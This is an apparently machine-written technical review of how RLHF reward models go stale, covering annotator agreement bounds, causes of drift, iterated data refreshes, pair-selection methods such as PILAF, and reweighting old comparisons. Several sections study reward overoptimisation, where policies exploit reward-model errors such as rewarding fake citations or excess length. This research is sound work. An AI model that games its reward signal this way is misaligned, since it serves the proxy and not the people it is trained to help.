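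When a reward model is used for training, its accuracy on the next batch matters more than its accuracy on its own batch. Meta released a version on 25 October that probably trained on scores from either the September or the October reward model. Both reward models agreed with annotators on only 56% of static pairs in the November batch. Yet in a test on users, that version increased the depth of engagement by 18.2% over the previous one. Engagement is a different target from annotators' approval, but the result suggests that a reward model can be useful even when its agreement rate is low. Reinforcement learning averages over many scores, so a weak signal that is mostly right can add up.

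### The annotators' own agreement

Disagreement among annotators limits how high these scores can go. Nie and colleagues don't report how often theirs agreed, but another of their experiments puts a rough limit on it. Three people judged each pair in a sample of user traffic. A reward model that trained on one randomly chosen label per pair then matched 60.2% of single labels, and 71.0% of labels on pairs where all three people agreed. If it did no worse than guessing on the other pairs, the share of unanimous pairs, $u$, can't have been more than about half:

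$$0.602 \ge 0.710\,u + 0.5\,(1-u) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le 0.49$$

When three annotators split two to one, two of them picked at random agree a third of the time. Two annotators picked at random therefore agreed on at most 66% of the pairs of replies. If a share $p$ of people prefers the more popular reply, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.66 when $p$ is 0.78. So a model that always predicted the more popular reply would match at most about 78% of individual labels.

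By that standard, a score of 57% is a quarter of the way from chance to the limit, and 74% is most of the way there. The limit is approximate for the four dated batches because annotators may have agreed more or less often on them.

### Why the drop may overstate ageing

The high scores on familiar batches are hard to reconcile with the results of the three-annotator experiment. In the table of dated batches, adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. In the three-annotator experiment, a baseline that hadn't trained on the experiment's data matched 59.0% of single labels, and models that had trained on it matched between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy by about 4 points.

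Such a large jump would make sense if some test pairs were also in the training data, or came from the same conversations. Nie and colleagues kept training conversations separate from the ones they used to compare versions of the policy, but they don't say whether they did so for this table. If the batches did overlap, the 72.5% overstates how often the September model agreed with annotators on new pairs, and its 57% on new batches would be close to what it could always do. The baseline may instead have already learned from similar data, which left the extra training little to add.

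Comparing only models that never trained on the test batch avoids this problem. On December's static pairs, the November model scored 61.9%, the October model 55.5% and the September model 57.5%. On November's, the October and September models scored 55.7% and 55.8%. Models a month or two fresher therefore scored at most about 6 points higher, and sometimes no higher. Even that gain could be partly due to the newer models' larger training sets. But the freshest model in these comparisons was already a month old, so they would miss any ageing in the first few weeks.

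### Harder pairs

A reward model's accuracy can also fall because the pairs become harder to judge. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, documented this while training an earlier Meta chat model. They collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. As the model improved, the share of pairs they rated nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell.

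While the policy was changing, Touvron and colleagues also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to harder ones. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens, new annotators joined, and existing ones became more practised. Any change in the reward model's accuracy over time would therefore have had several possible causes.

Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it trains on the latest policy's outputs. They held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, which could have shown how quickly, but they report only the combined results. They do break accuracy down by how strongly annotators preferred their choice:

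| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

We can use these figures to estimate how much the difficulty of the pairs could affect accuracy. Suppose an early batch has 40% of its pairs in the top category, then 30%, 20% and 10% in the others, and a later batch has the reverse. The helpfulness model's accuracy would fall from 70% to 62% even if it judged every kind of pair exactly as well as before. This drop would also do less harm than its size suggests, because training towards the wrong response matters little when the two are nearly equal. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on distinct responses matters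 most.

Harder test pairs probably explain little of the drop in Meta's 2024 records. The December reward model scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on all four static batches, so none seems to have been much harder than the others. The October model also scored 72.1% on October's pairs, and it should have scored lower if they were simply harder. This argument is weaker if the test pairs were in the training data, because a model can do well on a hard pair once it has trained on the answer.

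### Changing prompts, instructions and people

A reward model may also fall behind because the product changed. On 30 September 2024, a week after the September batch, Meta released a version that could add images to a chat without being asked. The September reward model may have had few replies with images to learn from. The questions annotators answered about each reply also changed as Meta added features and found new faults. After the 25 November version used too many emojis, Meta revised the annotation guidelines. A reward model that had correctly learned the old guidelines would then have agreed less with annotators, even on the same pairs.

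Nie and colleagues say they kept the guidelines consistent and changed them as little as possible. The results give this some support, because the November model did better on the December batch than either earlier model did on its next batch. If the new emoji guidelines were already in use by late December, they can't have done much harm.

People's preferences can also change while the instructions stay the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this with 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person made 60 choices per session in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was close. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give the same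 answer on two occasions only 68% of the time.

Random changes of this kind lower the best score a reward model can reach, but they don't make it age, because their effect doesn't grow over time. A reward model ages only if preferences move in some direction. Keswani and colleagues found signs of such movement in the 153 people whose choices were least consistent. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's answers from later sessions. For these people, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. The rise was smaller for everyone else.

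That study had no policy, so people's judgements can drift from a model even when what they are judging stays the same. But chat replies are very different from kidney patients, and individual shifts would partly cancel out in a large pool of annotators. A change in the pool itself, such as a new vendor, could easily matter more.

### Separating the causes

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, changed prompts and responses separately. They changed only the prompts by training reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and testing them on news summaries that the same people had judged. They changed only the responses by having Llama 3 8B answer the same prompts, both before and after several rounds of preference training. GPT-4 labelled those responses by the same procedure that had produced the training labels.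 *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also shifted prompts, responses or both, and measured whether a reward model's confidence still matched its accuracy.

Lin and colleagues mainly compared an ordinary reward model with a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the ordinary reward model did better in over 90% of the tests on data from other sources. So two reward models can be equally accurate on pairs from the original dataset and still age at different rates.

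These experiments didn't match the old and new pairs for difficulty, and people didn't judge the new responses. A fuller test would need saved copies of an old and a new policy. Both would respond to the same prompts, and the same annotators would judge all the pairs mixed together, without knowing which policy wrote them. Several annotators would judge each pair, so researchers could match old and new pairs by how often they agreed. One reward model would train only on comparisons from the old policy, and another only on the same number from the new policy. Meta's models can't be used this way because each one also trained on all the earlier batches.

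Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of reward model $i$ on pairs from policy $j$, with $o$ for old and $n$ for new. If each reward model has the same advantage on the kind of pairs it trained on, then

$$\text{staleness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{oo} - a_{on}) - (a_{no} - a_{nn})\big]$$

$$\text{difficulty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{oo} - a_{on}) + (a_{no} - a_{nn})\big]$$

Suppose the old reward model scores 72% on old pairs and 58% on new ones, while the new reward model scores 66% and 70%. Staleness then accounts for 9 points of the old model's 14-point drop, and harder pairs account for the other 5. If the matching worked perfectly, the part due to harder pairs would be close to zero.

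The annotators could also re-judge some of the original training pairs under the current guidelines to detect changes in people or instructions. If their new choices differ from the old labels more often than expected from ordinary inconsistency, the standard for judging has changed, and the reward model would be out of date even if the policy had not changed.

With 1,000 pairs from each policy, the estimate of staleness would be accurate to within about 3 points. Five judgements per pair would make 10,000 in total, equal to 4% of the number of comparisons that Touvron and colleagues collected in their last weekly batch.

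## Does fresh human data restore agreement?

Fresh comparisons restore much, but not all, of the agreement. In simulations, retraining reward models on the current policy's outputs led to better policies, even when each reward model learned from the same number of comparisons as the first. The gains shrank after about three rounds, some overoptimisation remained, and policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. Fresh data also did better in an Anthropic experiment with human judges and equal-sized datasets. It is much less clear how often to collect fresh data.

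### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated refreshes of the preference data on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the preferences in place of human annotators.

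In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, always from the same starting checkpoint, and trained the policy on its scores for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most settings. The KL penalty was very small ($\beta = 0.0001$), so the policy could move hundreds of nats from its starting point.

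This loop leaves three choices open. Developers have to decide which of the collected comparisons to train on, whether to combine the new reward model with earlier ones, and where the policy should start each round. Wolf and colleagues tested several options for each:

| Choice | Options tested | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All batches; an equal sample from each batch; newest batch only | All batches did best, and the newest batch alone did slightly worse than the sample |
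| Reward models | Newest only; average score; lowest score; average of the weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved a lot with 160 million |
| Starting policy | Original policy; previous round's policy; a point between earlier policies | The original policy was the most reliable |

In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By round four, it stayed positive at those distances for every method of choosing comparisons, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Refreshing the comparisons therefore delayed or softened the collapse.

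The gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round. But average scores can match while individual scores differ, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the two distributions of scores. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance, then measured the difference between them using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy shrank as the policy's responses became more like the reward model's training data, then grew again as they became less like it. This happened in every round, but fastest in round one.

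Neither the average scores nor their distributions measure how often the gold model and the reward model agree about which response is better. If the gold model scores one response 1 and another −1, and the reward model gives them the opposite scores, the averages and distributions match perfectly even though the models disagree. The rising gold scores are better evidence that agreement improved, because training on a reward model that ranked responses wrongly would be unlikely to raise them.

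### Fresh data and more data

Refreshing usually trains the reward model on newer responses and on more data. The runs that used only the newest batch help to separate these effects. Their round-four reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the round-one model, and the policy started from the same place. The round-four run still did much better at large distances, so the improvement came from which responses the gold model had labelled.

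This is the experiment's best evidence for the effect of freshness itself, but it has two weaknesses. Wolf and colleagues ran this setting with only four seeds. The newest batch also depended indirectly on 3,000 earlier comparisons, which had trained the reward models that shaped the policy behind the new responses. Those comparisons still had to be collected, even though they were later discarded.

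Training on all four batches gave the reward model more data as well as fresh data. By round four, it had 4,000 comparisons, and its policy had the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. These datasets were so small that extra comparisons probably mattered more than they would in production. Gao and colleagues had found that their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues started with half that number. Without a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's outputs, the experiment can't show how much of the advantage of keeping every batch comes from quantity alone.

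### Combining reward models

Keeping old reward models might preserve what they learned without retraining on all the old data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models was not significantly better than using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score nearly matched training on all the data by round four. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during training, so they need more computation each round.

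Taking the lowest score among the reward models can help when their errors differ between rounds. If the first reward model overrates fake citations and the second doesn't, a response with fake citations gets the second model's low score. But a good response that either model underrates also gets a low score. And if all the reward models share an error, taking the lowest score doesn't correct it.

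### Policies that did not recover

Restarting each round from the original policy worked better than continuing from the previous one, even though it discards the previous round's progress. In the runs that continued, the policy overoptimised in rounds one and two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that drew their comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round.

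Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy: the policy's responses had become too uniform. A refresh adds little information about alternatives that the policy no longer writes. Suppose a policy gives the same bad answer to a prompt 99.9% of the time. If it writes two responses to each of 1,000 such prompts, only about two of the 1,000 pairs will contain anything else. Even if the reward model scores the bad answer correctly, the policy will rarely produce a better one to be rewarded.

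Exact theory is too optimistic here because a real policy learns only from responses it samples. In the fake-citation example, one round of exact training on a corrected reward model removed most of the fake citations.

The compromise was to start between earlier policies. If $\theta_k^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_k^{\text{end}}$ are the policy's weights before and after round $k$, the next round starts from

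$$\theta_{k+1}^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_k^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_k^{\text{end}}$$

where $\eta = 0$ restarts from the original and $\eta = 1$ continues from the latest policy. On average these runs improved steadily, but some badly overoptimised seeds never recovered. The larger reward models helped a good deal, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that this method might catch up with full restarts after more rounds. Stopping each round before the policy overoptimises should also help.

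### Why the gains level off

Most methods gained little after the third round, partly because the reward model's errors had shrunk, leaving less to correct. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under all settings. The loop also isn't guaranteed to converge, because each new reward model changes the policy and therefore the responses it has to score.

Wolf and colleagues connect this to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose predictions change the data they will later face. A reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ is *performatively stable* if

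$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of responses from a policy trained on that reward model, and $\ell$ is the reward model's loss. In words, if developers train a policy on the reward model, collect fresh comparisons of the policy's responses, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons, they get the same reward model.

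Repeated retraining provably converges to such a point if the loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates the second condition, since a small change in scores can produce a very different policy.

The earlier length example shows how the loop can fail to settle. The reward model could only multiply length by some number. It learned a positive number from responses of about 100 words, and training then lengthened the policy's responses to about 300 words, well past the ideal. If developers retrain the reward model on only the newest batch, the number turns negative. If they then restart the policy at 100 words, training shortens its responses below that. The next batch turns the number positive again, and the cycle repeats. Each refresh restores agreement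 on the responses just collected, but only until the next round of training.

### Weekly refreshes with human annotators

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early refresh loop at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly every week, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and had the crowdworkers chat with the new policies. They deployed several versions at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied.

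They had found that reward models were less reliable among high-scoring responses, and suspected that the data had too few comparisons of those responses. A policy trained to score well produces such responses, so having people compare its outputs should supply the missing data.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this loop to policies trained on the original static dataset. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The refreshed dataset was about 20% larger, the reinforcement learning used better settings, and the reward model could read 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024.

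They therefore ran a controlled comparison with 52-billion-parameter models, looking only at helpfulness. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models. The other learned from an equally large mix of about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 from models that picked their best response using an early reward model, and 15,000 from policies in the weekly loop. All other settings were identical. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

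This is strong evidence that newer comparisons are worth more than additional old ones, and it comes from human judgments instead of a gold model. But the experiment compared only two training runs, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because the mixed dataset was also more varied and a third of it came from picking the best of several responses. The policies that wrote the newest responses had also benefited from many comparisons outside the 44,000, so the final datasets matched in size but not in the total human work behind them.

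Fresh human data did not restore agreement to its old level. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on all of the data and tested it on three kinds of held-out comparisons. It matched the crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% from the models that picked their best response and 67% from the weekly policies. They attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart, which is plausible. If so, the highest achievable agreement is also lower, and their method should be judged against that. But crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training also did not match the reward models' predictions, so some real disagreement probably remained.

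There is no figure for how a reward model trained only on the early data would have scored on the newest pairs. In the records of Nie and colleagues, which are a rough substitute, adding a batch mainly raised accuracy on that batch, though the gain may be smaller than the figures suggest.

### Keeping or dropping old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues recommend keeping every batch, but Meta took what looks like the opposite approach when it trained the vision version of Llama 3 in 2024. It kept only recent human comparisons and dropped batches whose responses had become too different from the current policy's, for instance because the pretrained model had changed.

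The difference is in what the comparisons were used for. Meta dropped old batches from DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs. Wolf and colleagues kept old batches to train a reward model, which then scored new responses. Meta combined the two approaches for the text version of Llama 3. In each of six rounds, it trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and ran DPO mainly on the newest ones.

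Old pairs are a poor fit for DPO because DPO adjusts the relative probability of the two responses in each pair. If the current policy would generate either response less than once in a billion attempts, DPO can make the preferred one ten times as likely as the other while both remain too rare to appear in practice. The update to the shared weights may still disturb other responses. A reward model can get more from the same pair. If it learns from an old response that people dislike invented citations, it may also detect them in new responses.

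The policy's starting point in each round also matters. In Wolf and colleagues' best runs, the policy restarted from the original every round and again produced the kinds of responses found in the early batches. A reward model that had forgotten those batches could have pushed it in the wrong direction early in the round. The early batches are less useful when the policy continues from its latest version.

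In the length example, a reward model trained only on responses of around 300 words correctly rewards a policy at 300 words for writing less, but it also rewards a policy at 100 words for writing less, which is wrong. Training on both batches doesn't help if the reward model can only multiply length by a number, because the batches cancel out and the number is zero. A reward model that can also use the square of the length can fit both batches and is then right for either policy. Keeping all the batches therefore makes most sense when the reward model is large enough to represent what they have in common and the annotation rules haven't changed.

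### The same label budget, spent at once or in stages

A team with a budget for 20,000 human comparisons could collect them all before training or save some for outputs from later policies. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on text-generation tasks where a simple rule supplied the correct score. One task rewarded the number of different nouns in a short text, and another rewarded using as many words as possible from a list of 30.

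The static runs used between 2,600 and 5,600 correct labels, depending on the task, all collected before training. The staged runs used the same totals but started with 1,600 labels and collected the rest during training, on the policy's responses. Each new set of labels updated a reward model, which then labelled tens of thousands of further responses. The staged runs scored higher on the word-list task and reached the maximum sooner on the noun task.

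Singhal and colleagues also gave the static methods 50,000 labels. They report that on these tasks, a few thousand labels collected during training still led to higher final scores than ten times as many collected at the start. This ratio probably won't carry over to chat models, because the policies for the two word tasks had only 125 million parameters and the scoring rules contained no human disagreement.

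A larger simulation from Google DeepMind points the same way. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices, one per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback, made the choices. They compared three basic schedules:

| Schedule | New choices between updates | What happens at an update |
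|---|---|---|
| Offline | None: all choices concern the original policy | One reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic | 25,600 | Both models retrained from scratch on all choices so far |
| Online | 64 | Both models adjusted slightly |

Both refreshed schedules did much better than the offline one. The larger headline gain, with fewer than 20,000 choices matching 200,000 offline ones, came from a fourth method that also selected which responses to compare. The claimed thousandfold gain in data efficiency at one million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves. The simulated judge that supplied the training choices also supplied the final win rates, so these results can't show whether people would prefer the policies by the same margin.

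A policy can fail for reasons that fresh labels don't fix. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they received new choices at every step. To prevent this, the team added a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly favours whatever the policy has just written.

Asghari and colleagues also state that periodic training improves as the interval shrinks, but they tested only one interval. Their online schedule differs from the periodic one in both how it trains the models and how often it collects labels. None of these comparisons varies the interval while keeping the number of labels and the training method fixed. They support collecting some labels later, but they don't show whether a team should collect new ones daily, weekly or monthly.

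Replacing the reward model more often may not always help. Ackermann and colleagues varied how long a summarisation policy trained before they replaced its reward model. They reweighted old comparisons instead of collecting new ones, so the experiment tests only the effect of replacement frequency. Longer intervals gave higher final gold scores and higher scores at the same KL divergence. Shorter intervals probably did worse because of the *value function*, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will get and has to readjust after each replacement. It was still inaccurate during roughly the first 20,000 training samples, and replacing the reward model every 10,000 samples worked badly. Shorter intervals could still do better if the total amount of training was small.

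Splitting a budget too finely also leaves too few labels at the start. Ten equal rounds from a budget of 10,000 would leave 1,000 comparisons for the first reward model. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by collecting most of their labels early. If $u$ is the fraction of training completed, the fraction of the additional labels they had collected by then was

$$1 - (1-u)^2$$

They retrained the reward model each time they had collected a set number of new labels, rather than at regular intervals in training, so the early refreshes came closer together. They didn't test other schedules.

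Evidence on the number of rounds is a little better. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a system that suggests search queries and is trained on scores from a model that predicts clicks. The paper reports a gain of 7.45 points on one task when the click model was updated between rounds, compared with 1.03 when it stayed fixed. After the third round, the gains were negligible or slightly negative. Clicks are a different signal from considered comparisons, but the levelling-off resembles that in Wolf and colleagues' runs. Neither result shows that three rounds is a general limit, because both depend on how far the policy moves in each round.

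Cost and annotation speed limit how often the data can be refreshed. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human preference pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70, and their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At those rates, a refresh of 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take three to five weeks. A policy that kept training during that time would have changed before the batch was complete. A small team might do better to collect 2,000 comparisons a week, or to pause training while it collects them, as Ziegler and colleagues did when labeling fell behind.

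### Which responses to label

Most pipelines sample both responses in a pair from the current policy. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, argue that this wastes some of the annotators' effort. Their method, whose name stands for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback, builds two variants of the current policy $\pi$:

$$\pi^+(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{r_\pi(y)}, \qquad \pi^-(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-r_\pi(y)}, \qquad r_\pi(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

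The score $r_\pi$ is high for responses that training has made more common, so $\pi^+$ goes further in the direction of training, while $\pi^-$ goes part of the way back. PILAF samples both responses from $\pi$ for half of the pairs, and one each from $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the other half.

In the fake-citation example, after one round with $\beta = 1$, the policy produces the fake-citation response C 5% of the time. Its $\pi^-$ is the original policy, which produces C 1% of the time, and its $\pi^+$ is the policy that another round of the same training would produce, which gives C 16% of the time. Sampling both responses from the current policy puts C in about 9% of pairs. PILAF raises this to about 13%, so annotators see more of a problem that is about to become common. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Feng and colleagues used, $\pi^-$ and $\pi^+$ stay much closer to the current policy.

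Their own justification is different. A reward model learns from predicted *probabilities* of human choice, but the policy's objective depends on *scores*. When two scores are already far apart, a large error in the gap barely changes the predicted probability, so the reward model learns little from it. If $\Delta$ is the current score gap between two responses, the exact version of PILAF samples the pair with a frequency proportional to

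$$\pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,\big(2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the reciprocal of the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at $\Delta$. Relative to ordinary sampling, a pair with a gap of 2 comes up 2.4 times as often as a pair with no gap, which makes up for the flatter curve. Feng and colleagues prove that improving the fit to human choices then moves the policy in nearly the same direction as improving its true objective. The practical version uses a fixed half-and-half split because the exact proportions take a lot of computation.

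The PILAF experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model as the simulated annotator. In the *iterative* setting, the reward model labelled a full set of responses, and the Llama model was then trained on it. In the *online* setting, the reward model labelled new responses at every training step. Higher scores and lower KL divergences are better.

| How the pair was sampled | Iterative: score | Iterative: KL | Online: score | Online: KL |
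|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the policy's own score | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest score in both settings, and the best result once the KL penalty was subtracted. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training, which Feng and colleagues count as a 40% saving in labels. Generating its pairs takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, which is worthwhile if human labeling is the main expense. In the online setting, though, PILAF scored only slightly higher than ordinary sampling, and its main benefit was lower KL divergence.

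Another test started from a policy that had overfitted to an old dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference while its score improved less and less. With PILAF, it fluctuated at first but ended with a higher score and a much lower KL divergence. This suggests that choosing responses differently might help some damaged policies recover, although Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies were damaged in a different way.

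Asghari and colleagues chose which pairs to label by how uncertain the reward model was about them. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, had the policy write 16 responses to each prompt, and requested a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. For a question about whether a passage was positive or negative, the predictions varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral". A choice between the responses in the second pair is more informative.

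That example may also explain why a simpler rule that Singhal and colleagues tried, labelling the pairs with the smallest score gap, worked only about as well as picking pairs at random on most tasks. A small gap can mean that the reward model is unsure which response is better, but it can also mean that the two responses mean the same thing. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs that its annotators rated as nearly equal. A close call between two quite different responses is in theory very informative, but with real annotators it may mostly reflect haste or habit.

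Annotators could also pick the best of $N$ responses, where $N$ is more than two. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce, because it makes each recorded comparison more useful. Finding the best of $N$ responses takes $N-1$ pairwise comparisons. The paper says it takes at most $\log_2 N$, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight responses, there are three rounds and seven comparisons, so the method saves effort only if people can pick a winner at a glance, as they often can with images. For long written answers, seven comparisons of well-chosen pairs would probably be more useful for training the reward model.

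## Can the original data be made to last with few or no new human labels?

Developers can get more out of old comparisons with few or no new labels, but they can't learn what people think of responses unlike any those people compared. In simulations, retraining the reward model on the same comparisons while the policy changed led to a better final policy with no new labels. In another experiment, ten labelled comparisons and a large stock of unlabelled responses were enough to reach 92% accuracy on a safety dataset. The case for trying such methods is strong because fresh comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and an old dataset may contain judgements that the first reward model made little use of.

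### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues argued that the reward model that best fits the first policy's responses may be the wrong one for a later policy, even with unlimited labels. They proposed retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those where the current policy is likely to write both responses.

The right weight for a comparison is the probability of seeing it under the current policy $\pi_t$, divided by its probability under the starting policy $\pi_0$. Each probability is a product of four things: the chance of the prompt, the chances of the two responses, and the chance that a person makes the recorded choice. The prompts and the people are the same in both cases, so those terms cancel and leave

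$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)\,\pi_t(y'|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\,\pi_0(y'|x)}$$

Multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$ gives, on average, the loss the reward model would have on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. This assumes that people would still make the same choice about the same pair, so the weights can't correct for a change in annotators or guidelines.

In the fake-citation example, four rounds with a moving reference raise B's probability from 29% to 34% and C's from 1% to 64%. These are increases by factors of 1.18 and 64, which multiply to give a human choice between B and C a weight of about 76. A's probability falls from 70% to 1.5%, so a choice between A and B gets a weight of 0.025. If annotators compared 10,000 pairs from the starting policy, about 4,060 would be A against B, 140 A against C, and 58 B against C. After reweighting, those 58 comparisons make up 94% of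 the total weight, so a reward model that had fitted the thousands of other pairs by getting these 58 wrong would now have to get them right.

Relying on so few comparisons makes the result noisy. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is about 66, so the 4,258 comparisons of different responses are worth no more than 66 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't help if no comparison includes C. If the starting policy had written C only once in a million responses, there would be a 2% chance of finding it anywhere in the 10,000 pairs.

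The noise is far worse for real responses, because the ratio for a response is a product over all its tokens. If the current policy makes every token 5% more likely, a 200-token response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights:

$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, and raising it to the power 0.001 brings almost everything close to 1. A raw weight of 1,000 would become 1.007 with the exponent alone and 1.002 with the cap as well. In the example, a B–C comparison would count about 0.6% more than an A–B comparison, compared with 3,000 times as much under the exact weights. Flattening still noticeably reduces the weight of responses that the policy has almost stopped writing. A pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely counts about 5% less.

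Recomputing the weights after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it every 100,000 training samples. They then retrain the reward model with the new weights, make the current policy the new KL reference, and reset the optimiser and the value function. Two retrainings lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

### How much did the weights contribute?

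Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters, which labelled 278,496 pairs from the starting policy. It also judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses:

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
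| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and the others are single runs. The gains are large for summaries but only about three points for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge in place of the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

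Much of this gain probably came from the new KL reference rather than the weights. In the single-seed comparison described earlier, moving the reference without retraining the reward model raised the win rate on summaries from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The reference change alone therefore gave about two thirds of the final improvement. The full method's 1.1-point lead after one retraining is smaller than the usual difference between seeds.

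Flattening the weights also makes it hard to attribute the rest of the gain to them. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Retraining also produces a reward model with slightly different errors, which might help by itself. A useful control would retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with equal weights.

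The method also requires knowing how likely the original policy was to write each response. That is easy when one known model wrote the whole dataset, but HelpSteer3's responses came from 17 models, so anyone applying the method to it would need the probabilities from all of them.

### Training on old preferences with new responses in view

An earlier method uses the current policy's responses directly, without labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from the observation that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt become more alike as the policy trains. They wanted to restore the spread without forgetting the human preferences. For $k$ responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ from the current policy, they measure the spread as

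$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

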